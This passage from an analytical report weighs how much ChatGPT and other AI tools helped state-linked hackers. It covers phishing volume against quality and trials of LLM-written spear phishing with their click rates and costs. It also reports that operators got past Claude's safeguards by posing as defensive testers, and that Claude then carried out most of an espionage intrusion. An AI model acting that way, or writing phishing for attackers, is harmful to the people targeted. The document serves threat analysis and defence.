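OpenAI wrote that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities" and that it saw no evidence that the operators got beyond "well-documented public techniques". The requests OpenAI described support this. Programmers have long known how to encrypt a connection or run commands on a remote computer, and anyone can download the scanning tools that the operators asked about.

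But this test compares ChatGPT's answers with everything the public already knows, not with what these operators knew. Millions of people can write a polite email in Japanese, but a hacking group without a Japanese speaker would struggle to correspond with a professor in Tokyo. If ChatGPT makes that correspondence possible, the group has gained a capability it lacked. The same is true if ChatGPT enables a programmer who has never used Go to write software in it.

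OpenAI considered the operators technically competent, so they could probably have written most of their code without help, though more slowly. They may have needed more help with languages, but translation software already met part of that need. Nobody has published an account of what the group's staff could do before they had ChatGPT.

### Speed, quality and scale

OpenAI said the operators sought an advantage in "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence". It said the likely gains were fewer language errors, quicker changes when something failed, and faster writing of "glue code", the short scripts that connect existing programs. It published no measurements of these gains.

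The history of GOVERSHELL is consistent with AI having sped up the programming. The WebSocket version appeared about two weeks after TE64. But a few competent programmers could keep up that pace without AI, and nobody knows how long the group had worked on each version before deploying it.

ChatGPT could improve the operators' drafts, but Volexity collected messages that contained errors, so any improvement did not extend to every message.

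Volexity thought scale mattered most. It said it did not have enough data to tell whether the group's use of LLMs had been a success, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But it expected the volume of tailored email, "even if sometimes in the wrong language", to produce "a significant number of opportunities" to get into targets' systems.

### More victims from worse emails

A group can do more harm without learning any new technique. Suppose a group writes 50 phishing emails a month by hand and 10 per cent of the recipients run the malware, so it infects five computers. The group then uses AI to write 500 emails a month. These emails are clumsier, and only 3 per cent of recipients run the malware, but the group now infects 15 computers a month, three times as many as before.

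The group gains from sending more emails as long as its success rate falls by a smaller factor than its volume rises. If it sent ten times as many, its success rate would have to drop below 1 per cent before the group was worse off. A finding of "no novel capability" is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm.

The example leaves out the greater risk of discovery from sending more emails. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the email to a security team, a campaign of 50 emails has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one report. With 500 emails, the chance is over 99 per cent. A single report may be enough for defenders to find the group's servers and warn everyone else.

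Reaching more targets is also less useful to a spy than to a thief. A limited number of people analyse Taiwanese chip companies for a living, and one of their computers may be more useful to an intelligence agency than 15 belonging to university admissions staff. But reaching more people can still help a spy who wants to get into a large organisation, because one careless employee may be enough.

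### Trials of AI-written phishing

The largest trial to compare AI with human spear phishing shows the same trade-off between quality and volume. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for staff addresses. Where it found public information, it had LLMs turn the results into a profile, chose a fictitious sender and wrote a personal email. The phishing system that the Phish and Scripts operators were researching would have worked much the same way. The trial even used a DeepSeek model to write the profiles, and many of its emails, like the group's, were conference invitations or offers of collaboration.

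A senior security researcher wrote to another 100 people individually, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
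| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The study gives a click rate of 10.0 per cent for personal AI emails because it counts emails sent rather than delivered. By either count, the researcher's emails drew more than twice as many clicks per email, but each took about seven minutes. The software took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of about three US cents. In the 11 hours and 40 minutes the researcher needed for 100 emails, it could have written about 930 on a single graphics processor. At the 10.0 per cent rate, those would have drawn about 93 clicks, compared with the researcher's 24.

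Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, since most recipients of the generic emails were staff with no public information online. In small groups of staff who did have such information, between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent clicked on the generic emails.

AI personalisation also worked worst on the people with the most public information about them, who clicked about half as often as the others. The emails based on their profiles used fewer specific details, and these people may have been more careful. Academics and think-tank analysts tend to publish a lot about themselves, so the technique may have helped less against UTA0388's targets than the average suggests.

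The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. The researchers also exempted their emails from the spam filter, but this made little difference, because the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check. More importantly, the trial counted only clicks. UTA0388's targets also had to download a compressed folder and open the program inside, and some who clicked would not have done both.

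Earlier and smaller trials had different results. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* reports a 2023 experiment with 112 participants, in which 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked in emails written by the model GPT-4. The rate was 69 to 79 per cent for emails that humans designed using a set of persuasion rules, and 19 to 28 per cent for the control emails.

A year later, AI seemed to have caught up. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) first reported the trial in which fully automated emails and those written by human experts both had a click rate of 54 per cent. But each of the trial's four groups had only about 25 members, so one person's click moved the rate by four percentage points. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored one to each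 person, which helps explain why the human did so much better in the German trial.

The choice of models may also explain some of the difference. The 2024 trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own computers, as a secretive attacker might. In a brief test, they found that ChatGPT produced better profiles. A group willing to use a commercial service could probably have done better than their 10 per cent.

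Other recent studies cannot measure uplift as directly. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, of whom 12 (11 per cent) clicked, but they sent no human-written emails for comparison. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) surveyed 180 American working adults and found that each added level of personalisation raised the odds of a stated intention to click by 28 per cent. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails. What people say about an email in a survey may differ from what they do at work.

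### Edited drafts and unchecked emails

The operators OpenAI watched edited their drafts, but some of the emails Volexity collected looked as though nobody had read them. The two companies may have seen different staff. One employee might have polished each draft in ChatGPT while a colleague with a quota pasted in whatever it produced.

They may also have seen different stages of the same work, if a mailing script introduced the mistakes after the operators had finished editing.

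A second AI model could have written the careless emails, and the operators' interest in DeepSeek makes this plausible. When Heiding and Lermen asked six models to write scam messages, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a Claude model were the least likely to help. Each of the other four, including DeepSeek's, complied with 70 per cent or more of the requests in at least one category.

Other operations have mixed tools in this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in Cambodia whose staff used ChatGPT by hand alongside an automated chatbot. It also covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

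No source settles which explanation is right for UTA0388. If another model wrote most of the emails, OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT deserves less weight, because it covers only part of the help the group got from AI.

### What OpenAI and Volexity could not measure

OpenAI could see requests and answers on its own platform, but not which drafts the operators sent or who opened them. It was also judging its own product and had a commercial interest in finding that the product had done little damage. That is no reason to dismiss the finding, especially as OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had written usable phishing emails, but outsiders cannot check the finding without the conversations. In its 2026 report on scams, OpenAI was more explicit about the limits of its evidence, saying that its main evidence of impact was what the scammers themselves had typed and that it could not verify their claims.

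Volexity saw only the emails that reached its customers and that it detected. Its sample may contain too many clumsy emails, since good ones are harder to notice. Volexity also sells protection against such attacks, so its commercial interest is the opposite of OpenAI's.

Neither company could compare the group's results with what the same people would have achieved without AI. Comparing the spring attacks with the summer ones would not show how much AI helped either, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when the operators began using ChatGPT, and Proofpoint and Volexity were watching different customers.

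### AI-assisted attacks after October 2025

OpenAI's finding concerns one group using the models of 2025. Within weeks, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much larger role for AI in another group's operation. Anthropic called this group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for most stages of its intrusions, from studying the targets to gathering data to steal.

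Claude independently carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation that Anthropic disrupted, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as a security company's defensive testing. They targeted about 30 organisations and breached a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

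The Phish and Scripts operators used ChatGPT to help with writing and programming, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude do most of the hacking. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it added to the hackers' abilities. A larger human team might have breached the same organisations, though more slowly. The GTG-1002 case is strong evidence that AI let the hackers work faster and at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that it made a new kind of attack possible.

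A later criminal case comes closer to a new capability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so it goes beyond well-documented public techniques. This one bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, though the attackers still needed a valid password.

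Google inferred that AI was used from the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. This reasoning resembles Volexity's. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it had no record of the conversations. The same report describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers most often used LLMs for research and troubleshooting, much as ordinary users do. By that measure, the Phish and Scripts requests were still typical in 2026.

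In August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that hackers had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw in attacks on government agencies the month before. According to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), the ministry traced the attacks overseas but did not mention China, and said the agencies had dealt with them.

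A day earlier, the Israeli security company Dream had described a team of AI agents that extracted scores of officials' passwords, stole personnel records from Taiwan's justice ministry and scanned its nuclear safety agency for weaknesses, all within four days. Blanchard and Satter reported the two accounts together but did not establish that they described the same attacks.

The closest later parallel to UTA0388's emails appeared in October 2026. *UAT-11985* (Chen, 2026), a report for the security company Cisco Talos, described a spear-phishing campaign against people at Taiwanese research organisations. Like UTA0388, the attackers invented the senders, but they used the names of real institutions and details of public events. Their links led to a fake Google login page that could capture both passwords and two-factor authentication codes.

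Several of the invitations had almost the same sentence structure despite covering different political subjects. Chen took this as a sign that the attackers had reused a prompt, but could not say conclusively whether an LLM had written the emails in full. A person working from a template could produce similar repetition. If AI did write them, it was able to produce mostly fluent invitations without the mixed languages found in UTA0388's worst emails.

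A shared interest in Taiwan is not enough to tie any of these operations to UTA0388. The group's own activity after OpenAI's bans is harder to trace. CyCraft's study, dated 30 December 2025, covers the campaigns Volexity had already described and adds no attacks from after the bans. This is weak evidence that the group stopped, because investigators had recognised its work by its related malware and servers. If the group replaced both, investigators might at first label its next campaign as a new cluster under another name.
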